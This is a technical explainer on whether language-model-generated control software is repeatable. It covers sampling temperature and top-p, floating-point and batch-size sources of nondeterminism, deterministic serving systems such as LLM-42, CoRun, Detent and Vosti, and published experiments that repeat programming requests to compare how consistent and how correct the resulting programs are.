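# Repeatability of code written by language models for software that controls machines

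## Temperature, top-p and what repeatable code means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, including source code, so it can turn a description in plain English into a working program. Engineers have begun to use these models to draft control software, which reads sensors and commands a physical machine such as a pump or a car's brakes. Many of them want the same request to produce the same program every time, and they try to achieve this by setting two numbers, temperature and top-p. Whether the model repeats itself, whether the program is correct, and whether anyone can show that it is correct are three separate questions.

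Faults in control software tend to do more harm than faults in other software, because the machine has already moved water or steel by the time anyone notices. When a spreadsheet macro goes wrong, someone can correct the figure or restore a backup.

The pumps at the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri filled a mountain-top reservoir that had no spillway, so the plant relied on its control system to stop them in time. On 14 December 2005 they ran too long, and the water went over the wall and broke the dam. As a last safeguard, the plant had two sensors that signalled a shutdown when they got wet. According to *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US energy regulator FERC, someone had changed the program so that the pumps stopped only if both sensors were wet, and both sat higher than the lowest point of the wall. No language model was involved,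 but the difference between "either sensor" and "both sensors" is a single word of code. With the sensors mounted that high, even a correct program would have acted late. The reservoir held 4,350 acre-feet (about 5.4 million cubic metres), and *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) puts the time it took to empty at about 25 minutes. The *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History* lists five people injured.

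An invented case is easier to follow in detail. A pump fills a tank, a sensor reports the level in whole per cent, and the plant needs the pump off at 90% or above:

```python
if level >= 90:
    pump = OFF
```

Replacing `>=` with `>` changes the rule to "stop the pump above 90%". Usually the tank fills one per cent further before the pump stops. But if an overflow pipe holds the water at exactly 90%, the reading never passes 90 and the pump never stops. Renaming `level` to `tank_level` throughout the program changes more characters but does not affect the pump.

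### From scores to tokens

A model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as `>=`. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the cycle in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities. Then the decoder, a separate piece of software, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

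Temperature enters at the softmax step. With z for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has just written `if level` and only three tokens can follow: `>` with a score of 2, `>=` with 1 and `==` with 0. At temperature 1, the formula raises e to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their total, 11.11, to get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of `>=` falls to roughly one in 22,000.

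Temperature does not change how the model ranks its options. Lowering it makes the model more likely to choose its top-ranked option, which here is `>`, the wrong rule for this tank.

Small chances of picking a token other than the top one add up over a whole program. If the top token had a probability of 0.999 at every step, the model would pick it every time in only about 82% of 200-token programs. One different token can change everything after it, because the model computes each later set of scores from text that includes that token.

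Temperature zero is meant to prevent such departures. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats the setting as a special case and switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. The source code of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, includes a comment to this effect.

With the same model weights, the same prompt and the same arithmetic, greedy decoding gives the same text every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, saw this when they ran a small model, Llama-3-8B, on their own processors with no speed optimisations. The output of the hosted models they queried at temperature zero did vary, probably because rounding in the arithmetic can depend on which other requests the server handles in the same batch. Sampling can also be repeatable. The decoder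 draws its random numbers from an algorithm, and Hydari and Iqbal show that fixing the algorithm's starting value, the seed, along with everything else produces the same program again. Temperature zero is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for identical text, and some models reject the setting.

### Why top-p = 1 adds nothing

Top-p restricts the decoder to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder then rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed this method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) under the name nucleus sampling.

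At temperature 1 with p = 0.9, the tokens `>` and `>=` have a combined probability of 0.91, so `==` is dropped and the other two are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. With p = 0.6, `>` reaches the threshold alone, so the decoder always picks it. With p = 1, all three tokens keep their original probabilities.

Setting top-p to one therefore does nothing to make output more repeatable, because that value disables the cut-off. Only a lower value could help, and at temperature zero even that makes no difference, because greedy decoding always takes the top token, which survives any cut-off. When the temperature is zero, vLLM's code sets top-p back to one, whatever value the user supplied. Atil and colleagues also found that top-p had little effect on determinism.

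### Four levels of sameness

"The same code" can mean at least four things. Two programs may have the same text, character for character. They may have the same syntax tree, which is the structure a compiler builds from the text after discarding comments and spacing. They may give the same outputs on a set of tests. Or they may behave the same on all possible inputs.

Changes to the tank rule show where the levels part company. The tests here are readings of 50, 85 and 95.

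| Change to `if level >= 90` | Same text | Same syntax tree | Same test outputs | Same behaviour on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a comment | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rename `level` throughout | no | only if the comparison ignores names | yes | yes |
| Write `not level < 90` | no | no | yes | for every number, yes |
| Write `level > 90` | no | no | yes | no, they differ at 90 |

A failed sensor may deliver the special value "not a number", and the two rules in the third row then behave differently. Any comparison with that value is false, so the original rule leaves the pump running, while the rewritten one stops it. "All inputs" therefore has to include unexpected values like this one.

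Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the first three levels directly in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They sent each programming task to the model five times and compared the five programs as text, as syntax trees and by their test outputs. They defined the output equivalence rate as the share of tests on which all the programs from one prompt give the same output. This measure is strict. If four programs agree on all ten tests and the fifth differs on three, the rate is 0.7.

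The fourth level is much harder to reach. No general procedure can decide whether any two programs behave alike on every input, so agreement on a finite set of tests has to serve as a substitute, as *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) states formally. How reliable that substitute is depends on the tests. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models rewrite Python programs without changing their behaviour, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. They found 933 rewrites that behaved differently from the original, and 202 of these, more than a fifth, passed every test in the existing suite. The true number of changed programs may be higher, since the generated inputs were only a sample.

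Such differences are easy to miss at boundaries. Blain (2026), in *IRONPROOF*, gives a hand-written example of two versions of a tax calculation, one with `<=` at the edge of each income bracket and the other with `<`. Both pass tests at incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000. A solver, which checks a whole range of inputs at once, found a difference at an income of exactly 191,950, where one program charges 46,068 and the other 61,424. Models also make this mistake in practice. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) includes a category for boundary errors, gives `<` in place of `<=` as a typical instance, and notes that these errors often go unnoticed until hidden tests expose them.

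A computer can check the tank rule with full certainty by trying all 101 possible sensor readings. But the output of a control program usually depends on earlier readings too. A rule that uses the last ten readings has 101^10 possible histories, about 10^20, which is far too many to try one by one.

### Repeating a mistake exactly

The four levels measure whether programs match each other, not whether they do what the plant needs. In the worked example, greedy decoding writes `>` on every run, so the model is perfectly repeatable, but every copy of the program fails to stop the pump at 90%. At temperature 1, the same model would get the rule right about a quarter of the time. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a model that sometimes gets a rule right get it wrong every time, though this is not an argument for a high temperature.

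The usual measures of repeatability have this blindness built in. Atil and colleagues count the questions on which every run gives an identical answer, whether or not the answer is right. Ouyang and colleagues treat two failed tests as the same output if the error messages match, so five programs that all crash in the same way can score a perfect output equivalence rate. (They also report a version of the rate that leaves errors out.)

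The opposite combination, varied text and sound programs, also occurs. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked several models for a priority queue, a standard data structure, at temperature zero, and scored repeatability and correctness separately. In Rust, ten runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced six different texts, and every one passed all 28 tests. Jacopin attributes the differences to variable names, comments and code organisation. Mistral Medium produced 50 different texts in 50 runs in both Python and Rust, but all 50 passed in Python, while only 31 compiled in Rust. The number of distinct texts is therefore little help, on its own, in judging whether the variation matters. These results come from a single task, and passing all 28 tests is sameness at the third level, not the fourth.

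### The generator and the saved program

All the variation described so far comes from the generator, which consists of the model, its decoder and the server it runs on. Once an engineer saves the generated program to a file, later runs of the model don't change it. Given the same inputs, timing and stored values, the program sends the machine the same commands each time. This is true whether the program was generated at high temperature, generated with greedy decoding or typed by a person.

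Repeatable generation matters mainly when an engineer generates a program again after testing it. An engineer who generates once, saves the file and tests that file has less need of it. Suppose an engineer tests a pump program on Monday and on Friday asks the model for a clearer comment, and the model rewrites the whole program. Monday's test results still apply if only the comment changed, but not if a `>=` has also become `>`, and rerunning the old tests may not catch that change. An ordinary file comparison would show it, provided someone kept the first file.

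Saving generated code gives no protection when the model runs as an agent, meaning that it keeps running while software passes its output straight on as actions. Hydari and Iqbal trace how a single different token can then become a different command, which changes what the system observes next and therefore what it does afterward. A machine controlled this way has no finished program to test, and variation in the model's output carries over into the machine's behavior.

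## Why the same prompt can give different code at temperature zero

Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at every step, so its output can change only if the scores change. On a shared server, the scores change slightly from one run to the next because the rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends on how many other requests the server is handling. These differences are usually too small to alter the text, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a small difference can change which one is chosen for the program.

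### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. Those seven digits give 128 steps between 8 and 16, so bfloat16 numbers in that range are 0.0625 apart. A result of 8.03 falls between 8 and 8.0625 and rounds to 8.

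Because every addition ends in a rounding like this, the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 6 + 2 + 0.03 + 0.03 from left to right first gives 8. Adding 0.03 makes 8.03, which rounds back to 8, and the same happens with the second 0.03, so the total is 8. Adding the numbers in pairs instead gives 8 and 0.06, and their sum, 8.06, rounds to 8.0625.

A score in a language model comes from thousands of such additions. Real routines usually keep the running total in a more precise format and round to bfloat16 only when they store a result, so the order of addition changes the result less often than in this example. But the model stores results in every layer, and a difference in one layer can spread to later ones. Even a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers.

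### How other requests change the order

A GPU, the kind of processor that runs most language models, is most efficient when it works on many requests at once. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a server that produced 845 tokens a second for ten requests and 931 for eleven, so the extra request hardly slowed the others. Servers therefore combine active requests into a batch, which requests join and leave between tokens. The batch size may vary widely while the model writes a 400-token pump program.

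Batch size can change the order in which kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, add numbers. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. A request processed alone would leave one core idle, so the kernel splits the sum. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and a last step adds the two results. If four such requests arrive together, both cores have enough work without splitting, so each sum is done on a single core, which adds a, b, c and d in turn.

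The same thing can happen to the tank rule. Suppose the model has written `if level`, the numbers that add up to the score of `>=` are 6, 2, 0.03 and 0.03, and `>` scores exactly 8 in either order. When the request is alone, `>=` scores 8.0625 and wins, so the pump stops at 90%. When three other requests share the batch, `>=` scores 8 and the two tokens tie. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, breaks a tie by taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. If that token is `>`, the pump keeps running at 90%, even though the prompt, model and settings are the same.

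In the earlier example, `>` led by a full point, which was too large a gap for rounding to close. Rounding can close a lead of 0.0625, which would correspond to probabilities of about 51.6% and 48.4% if those two tokens were the only options. So rounding can decide, more or less arbitrarily, between tokens with nearly equal scores, but it does not make greedy decoding pick tokens that the model scores as unlikely.

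Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a near tie of this kind in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after identical text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Under the softmax formula, the probabilities in the first run correspond to a gap of about 0.125 between the two words' logits, or two bfloat16 steps in the range from 8 to 16.

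### From one token to a different program

Once one token differs between two runs, the model computes all its later scores from a different text. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again under load so that the batches varied, and compared 512 tokens of each output. Usually the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some outputs matched to the end. But after the first difference, most outputs had a second one almost immediately. A token-by-token comparison somewhat overstates how much the outputs differ, because a single extra word shifts the position of every later token, so later lines can count as different even when their text is the same.

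Small chances of a flip add up over a long text, just as small chances of sampling a different token do. If each token had a 0.05% chance of flipping, independently of the others, the chance that a 400-token program diverged somewhere would be

$$1 - 0.9995^{400} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. For 2,000 tokens it would be 63%. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can easily produce 10,000 tokens, and at that length divergence would be almost certain (over 99%).

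The 0.05% is an illustrative assumption. Real flips cluster where the top tokens are nearly tied, rather than spreading evenly. A short program may never diverge if the top token is well ahead at every step, but a single near tie near the beginning can make the runs diverge every day.

### The Thinking Machines Lab experiment

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), argues against what was then the usual explanation for these differences, a race between GPU cores. In such a race, each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first and can differ from run to run. Some kernels do work this way, using an operation called an atomic add, but the computation that produces a token typically contains none. The article's counterexample is a short script that multiplies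 the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits every time.

Changing the batch size does change the result. A second script multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two answers for that row differ in the same way each time the script runs. A server is therefore deterministic in the strict sense that it produces the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests. But a user controls only one of those requests, and the rest depend on how busy the server is. The same applies to servers that use other kinds of processor.

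A race between cores would be hard to control, but a server's operator can control batch sizes or use kernels whose results do not depend on them. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from the paper by Yuan and colleagues as one example of the older explanation. The paper's measurements are valid under either explanation, because they compare different batch sizes and machines rather than repeated runs of an identical batch.

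To measure the effect in practice, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged in a sentence about where Feynman was born, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The prompt did not ask for code, so this result doesn't show how often programs vary, but the mechanism is not specific to prose.

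The remedy was to replace the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in a fixed order and so give the same numerical result whatever else is in the batch. Only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to the tokens before it) needed the change, because only they involve long sums. Attention was the hardest. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when the GPU has idle cores, and into a different number of groups when it doesn't. The batch-invariant kernel always uses the same group size, for instance three groups of 256 and a remainder of 232, so the order of addition stays the same however busy the GPU is.

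With these kernels in place, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the fix slowed generation. In a separate test, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. That test used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one that gave 80 different completions. A summary by Willison (2025), which has the same title as the original, mentions only the smaller model, so readers could easily attribute both results to that model.

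Developers adopted the method quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that same month, and vLLM now also has a batch-invariant mode.

### Different machines and number formats

Batch size is one of several things that can change the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They counted the problems on which the twelve outputs were not all the same. The table gives the results for the medium-difficulty problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks.

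| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 35% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 48% | 3% |

The first two are reasoning models, and their long outputs give rounding more chances to change a token. In bfloat16, the first difference appeared within the first 55 tokens on average for all four models. These percentages apply when a prompt is moved between machines and batch sizes. Repeating a request on one server should give lower figures.

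The number of correct solutions varied much less than the text did. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of accuracy on these problems across the twelve set-ups was between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points. Most of the textual differences evidently did not affect whether a program passed its tests, although accuracy can also stay steady when some solutions change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

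Finer number formats make flips less likely. Between 8 and 16, numbers in the 32-bit format, float32, are about a millionth apart, compared with 0.0625 in bfloat16, so a near tie has to be far closer before rounding can flip it. But full float32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation, using 34% less memory than full float32. Both options make flips rare, as the last column of the table shows, but neither guarantees identical text because the order of addition still varies.

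### Cheaper ways to get exact repetition

Batch-invariant modes guarantee repeatability within limits, but they are slow. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard modes. It also describes a test in which two models answered 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, using SGLang's standard settings and greedy decoding. Load alone changed the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 from Llama-3.1-70B, and changed the final numerical answer in 33 and 16 cases respectively. With SGLang's deterministic mode on, load changed none of the text.

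Several systems published in 2026 aim for the same guarantee with less overhead. LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server generate tokens the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. Once a request has a set number of new tokens, such as 64, the server runs the model over them again in a block of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If the second pass gives the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the token from the second pass, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, because small differences left over from the fast pass could otherwise affect later tokens.

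The second pass checks only for consistency. If the fixed-order arithmetic gives `>` a slightly higher score than `>=`, LLM-42 will replace a correct `>=` with `>` every time.

LLM-42's advantage is that determinism can be turned on for individual requests. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a single deterministic request in a batch of eleven cut the throughput of SGLang's deterministic mode to about 415 tokens a second, because every request had to use the slow kernels. LLM-42 reached 911, compared with 931 without determinism. It does less well when every request must be deterministic, though published results differ on how much less. In that case, its developers still found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of their workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels, and Xin and colleagues measured a median latency about four to five times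 that of their own system. The results may differ partly because SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the newer version that Xin and colleagues used as in the version on which LLM-42 was built.

The type of model matters too. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 threw away 18% of its fast tokens on Qwen3-8B but 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a tiny shift can send a token to a different sub-network, after which the two passes do different calculations.

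CoRun, developed by Zhao and colleagues, removes the variation in batch size instead. Most fast kernels already give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. So CoRun processes each prompt by itself, then generates tokens in a batch of fixed size, for example 256 places, and fills the empty places with dummy entries. On three large models this gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The dummy entries waste little computation when the server is busy but much more when it is quiet. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. The claim that outputs are identical rests mostly on a mathematical argument, because the experiment checked only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens for each.

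Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but the serving software switches between them according to batch size, and two kernels may round the same sum differently. Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, analyses the code that selects the kernel, finds the few values through which the batch can influence the selection, and fixes them before the server starts. Llama-3.1-70B had six such values. A tuning step then picks the fastest permitted settings for the expected traffic. With Detent, every request was deterministic, and latency was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard figure.

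That speed depends on the traffic staying as expected. In the worst case Xin and colleagues tested, long documents took 4.17 times as long to process with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for those documents. Retuning restores the speed, but the new settings can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the text the model produces.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University paper that prioritises proof over speed, defines a deterministic server as one where, with a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and sampling state always produce scores identical to the last bit at every position. The paper then tests existing systems against that definition. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, which has a different attention design, neither vLLM's mode nor SGLang's passed fully. In one configuration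 of vLLM's mode, changing the batch altered the scores in 103 of 296 comparisons. These failures show that a deterministic mode that works for one model may not work for another. Users would not necessarily have seen different text, because a score can change without changing the token.

Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. A machine-checked proof shows that scheduling, batching and reusing stored results cannot change its scores if the compiler and the GPU behave as specified. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

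| System | How it fixes the order of addition | Speed its developers report | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Reruns fast output in fixed-size blocks and rolls back mismatches | Within 3% of standard throughput with one deterministic request in eleven | Few requests need repetition |
| CoRun | Processes prompts singly and pads batches to one size | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Busy servers, all requests deterministic |
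| Detent | Fixes the values that decide which kernel runs | 1.04–1.17 times standard latency | Predictable traffic |
| Vosti | Uses one fixed set of kernels, with a formal proof | 1.36–3.19 times the generation speed of vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Cases that call for proof |

The speeds come from different models, GPUs and baselines, so the rows do not amount to a ranking.

### What has to stay fixed

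Each of the four guarantees applies to one model on one set-up. Zhao and colleagues say CoRun requires the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs. Detent also requires the same tuned settings. A software update or a move to a newer GPU can therefore change a program even under a guarantee of exact repetition. An engineer who wants the same pump controller program next year would have to keep either the program itself or the prompt and the whole set-up.

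*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which aims to produce bit-for-bit identical results on different generations of GPU. It uses batch-invariant kernels and restricts all arithmetic to one standardised operation, a multiplication followed by an addition with a single rounding at the end. Every GPU that complies with the standard must carry out this operation in the same way.

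For an engineer with a private server, processing one request at a time is simpler than using any of these systems. It removes the effect of other users' requests, and it is close to what Atil and colleagues did when they got identical text from their own machine. It would be far too slow for a public service, but someone drafting a few control programs doesn't need much throughput.

Even then, the output can change because many servers store intermediate results from a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt opens with the same text. Repeating a request to check whether the answer changes triggers this reuse. In tests by Qin and colleagues, standard vLLM running Llama-3.1-8B gave identical scores with and without reuse in only 3 of 14 comparisons. The engineer would have to switch the feature off or use a deterministic mode that handles it correctly for the model in question.

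Customers of a hosted model can't do any of this, because they don't control the batches or the kernels. Fixing the seed usually does not help either, as Hydari and Iqbal note, because the variation comes from the provider's servers. Providers make different promises about repetition, and few of their customers can check them. Whoever runs the server chooses whether to provide exact repetition at temperature zero, and the overhead of doing so is known and falling.

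## Experiments that repeat the same programming request

Rounding on a shared server can change a program's text, but an engineer also needs to know how often the change affects what the program does. Engineers can measure this directly by sending a model the same programming task several times and comparing the results. Researchers have done this since 2023, mostly with short Python and Java problems. The programs often differed in text even at temperature zero, and sometimes in behaviour. Lowering the temperature made both correct and incorrect programs more consistent.

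### Five programs for each of 829 problems

Ouyang and colleagues ran the founding experiment. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated, but later studies still use its design and measures. The researchers took 829 problems from three public collections: 165 competition problems from CodeContests, 500 from APPS and 164 short functions from HumanEval. They sent each problem to the model five times, asked for Python and left top-p at one. Then they ran every program on the collection's own tests, which averaged 204 per problem in CodeContests, 80 in APPS and 9 in HumanEval, and recorded all the outputs, including the wrong ones.

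The output equivalence rate measured behaviour, and the test pass rate measured correctness. The text measure split each program at its spaces and calculated how much of one program reappears, in the same order, in another, with a value of 1 meaning that all of it does.

The table gives the share of problems on which the five GPT-3.5 programs had no test output in common (an output equivalence rate of zero).

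| Collection | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 47.56% | 18.29% |

These figures can overstate how much the programs differ, because one program that crashes on every test can bring the rate to zero even if the other four agree completely. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the programs two at a time, and on HumanEval at temperature 1, pairs agreed on 67% of tests on average. Their comment that most such problems produced programs with "completely different semantics" is therefore too strong.

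Still, programs written for the same problem often differed in whether they worked. At temperature 1, on 65 of the 164 HumanEval problems, at least one of the five programs passed every test while another failed every test.

Lowering the temperature to zero made the programs' outputs agree more often but did not help the programs pass more tests. On CodeContests, the average output equivalence rate rose from 0.09 at temperature 1 to 0.18 at 0.5 and 0.37 at zero. The average test pass rate was 16% at temperatures 1 and 0.5, and 15% at zero.

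A user can also ask for five programs in a single request instead of making five separate requests. On CodeContests at temperature 1, the output equivalence rate was 0.09 either way. At temperature zero, it was 1.00 for the single request and 0.37 for separate requests. The programs from the single request also matched as text. They probably shared a batch, so that rounding affected all five alike, but the study did not test this. The two figures may also cover different sets of problems, because the percentages published for the single request are consistent with a total of 83 problems, not 165. Even so, an engineer who checks repeatability by asking for five answers at once may overestimate it.

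The matching programs passed only 18% of their tests on average. When the researchers excluded errors from the comparison, the agreement rate fell from 1.00 to 0.81, so some of the agreement consisted of identical errors.

The comparison with GPT-4, again on CodeContests, came out as follows.

| Model and temperature | Average output equivalence rate | Problems with no shared output | Text overlap |
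|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1 | 0.09 | 75.76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, temperature 1 | 0.35 | 46.06% | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | 0.37 | 43.64% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 0.37 | 41.21% | 0.61 |

GPT-4 was almost as repeatable at temperature 1 as either model was at temperature zero, so lowering its temperature helped very little. The paper's text describes GPT-4 as only slightly more deterministic than the other model at temperature 1, but its table shows a larger gap. The same temperature can evidently produce very different amounts of variation in two models, possibly because a model that gives its top token a very high probability will seldom pick another, even at temperature 1. GPT-4 was more consistent but not more accurate, passing an average of 14% of tests at both temperatures.

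The wording of the request also affected repeatability. At temperature zero, asking for code "as concise as possible" raised the text overlap from 0.61 to 0.70, while asking the model to write out its reasoning first lowered it to 0.38. The overlap may have dropped because written reasoning makes the output longer. However, the reasoning prompt also raised the average pass rate from 15% to 19%.

Programs written for problems with longer descriptions tended to vary more in text and structure. But programs whose syntax trees had little in common could still all pass every test, as they did for one problem about telephone poles in a city.

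### Ten runs at "deterministic" settings

Atil and colleagues used a temperature of zero, a top-p of one and a fixed seed, which are settings an engineer might choose to make code repeatable. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for 100 college mathematics questions, with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Model | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy | Right at least once | Right every time |
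|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 89% | 38% | 39% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 50% | 69% | 88% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 25% | 54.5% | 85% | 22% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 7% | 31.5% | 75% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 22% | 22.5% | 50% | 4% |

GPT-3.5 was by far the most repeatable of the five models, but it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 55 of the 100 math questions. GPT-4o never gave identical text all ten times, yet it was right much more often.

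College mathematics was among the least stable question sets. On questions about whether a path ends where it started, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but identical text for only 46%. The differences in wording wouldn't matter to a person, but they might cause errors in software that requires a fixed format.

Longer answers varied more, both in their text and in the option chosen. Code may therefore vary more too, since programs tend to be longer than answers to multiple-choice questions. The percentages don't apply to code, however, because many different texts can count as the same answer to a four-option question, whereas two programs can differ on a single input out of thousands. Atil and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 further on their own questions and found this private version more stable. They suspect this was because its requests could not be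 batched with other customers' requests.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between a hosted model and a small open one. At temperature zero, exact repeats of a prompt gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Small changes to the prompt raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new output. So an engineer who retypes a prompt from memory may introduce more variation than the server does.

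### Solved once and solved every time

The last two columns of the mathematics table show that models solve many more problems at least once than they solve every time. The same is true for code. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (Er, İlhan and Kuran, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 20 short faulty Python programs, with three repair attempts per program at each of three temperatures. At temperature zero, 42 of the 60 repairs (70%) passed their tests. The model repaired 18 of the 20 programs at least once but only 11 all three times.

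One repair attempt per program produces about 14 working programs on average. Three attempts per program can produce 18 if there is a reliable way to pick the best repair. All three attempts work for 11 programs.

The number of programs repaired on every attempt fell to 10 at temperature 0.5 and 8 at temperature 1. Chance could account for much of that decline because there were so few programs and attempts. As the temperature rose, some programs got fewer working repairs and others got more. Bucketsort, a sorting routine, got one working repair in three attempts at temperature 0 and three in three at temperature 1. Er and colleagues use "output equivalence rate" to mean the overall pass rate, so their 0.70 is not comparable with the figures from Ouyang and colleagues.

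The largest study of this kind is *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, by Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson at Imperial College London. They wrote 60 question templates with numbers or short strings left blank. One template asks for the sum of all even integers in a list between two positions, which are left blank. They filled each template in 100 ways and put each of the resulting 6,000 questions to 22 models, five times at temperature zero and five times at the model's default temperature, which produced 1.32 million answers. A program counted as correct if it passed a fixed set of tests and matched a reference solution on random inputs.

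Each template has three scores. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Correctness potential is the share of questions the model gets right at least once in five tries, and consistent correctness is the share it gets right all five times.

Setting the temperature to zero clearly improved consistent correctness for seven of the 22 models, by an amount the researchers judged large enough to matter in practice. It made no practical difference to accuracy for any model. Correctness potential tended to fall slightly, because a model that writes five similar programs has fewer different chances to be right.

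The researchers also sorted the 60 templates by how each model did on them. The counts for four models show how temperature zero affects both successes and failures.

| Model and temperature | Every answer right | Every question right at least once, but not every time | Some questions never right | No answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, default | 2 | 27 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero | 20 | 2 | 26 | 12 |
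| GPT-4, default | 8 | 29 | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-4, zero | 25 | 7 | 25 | 3 |
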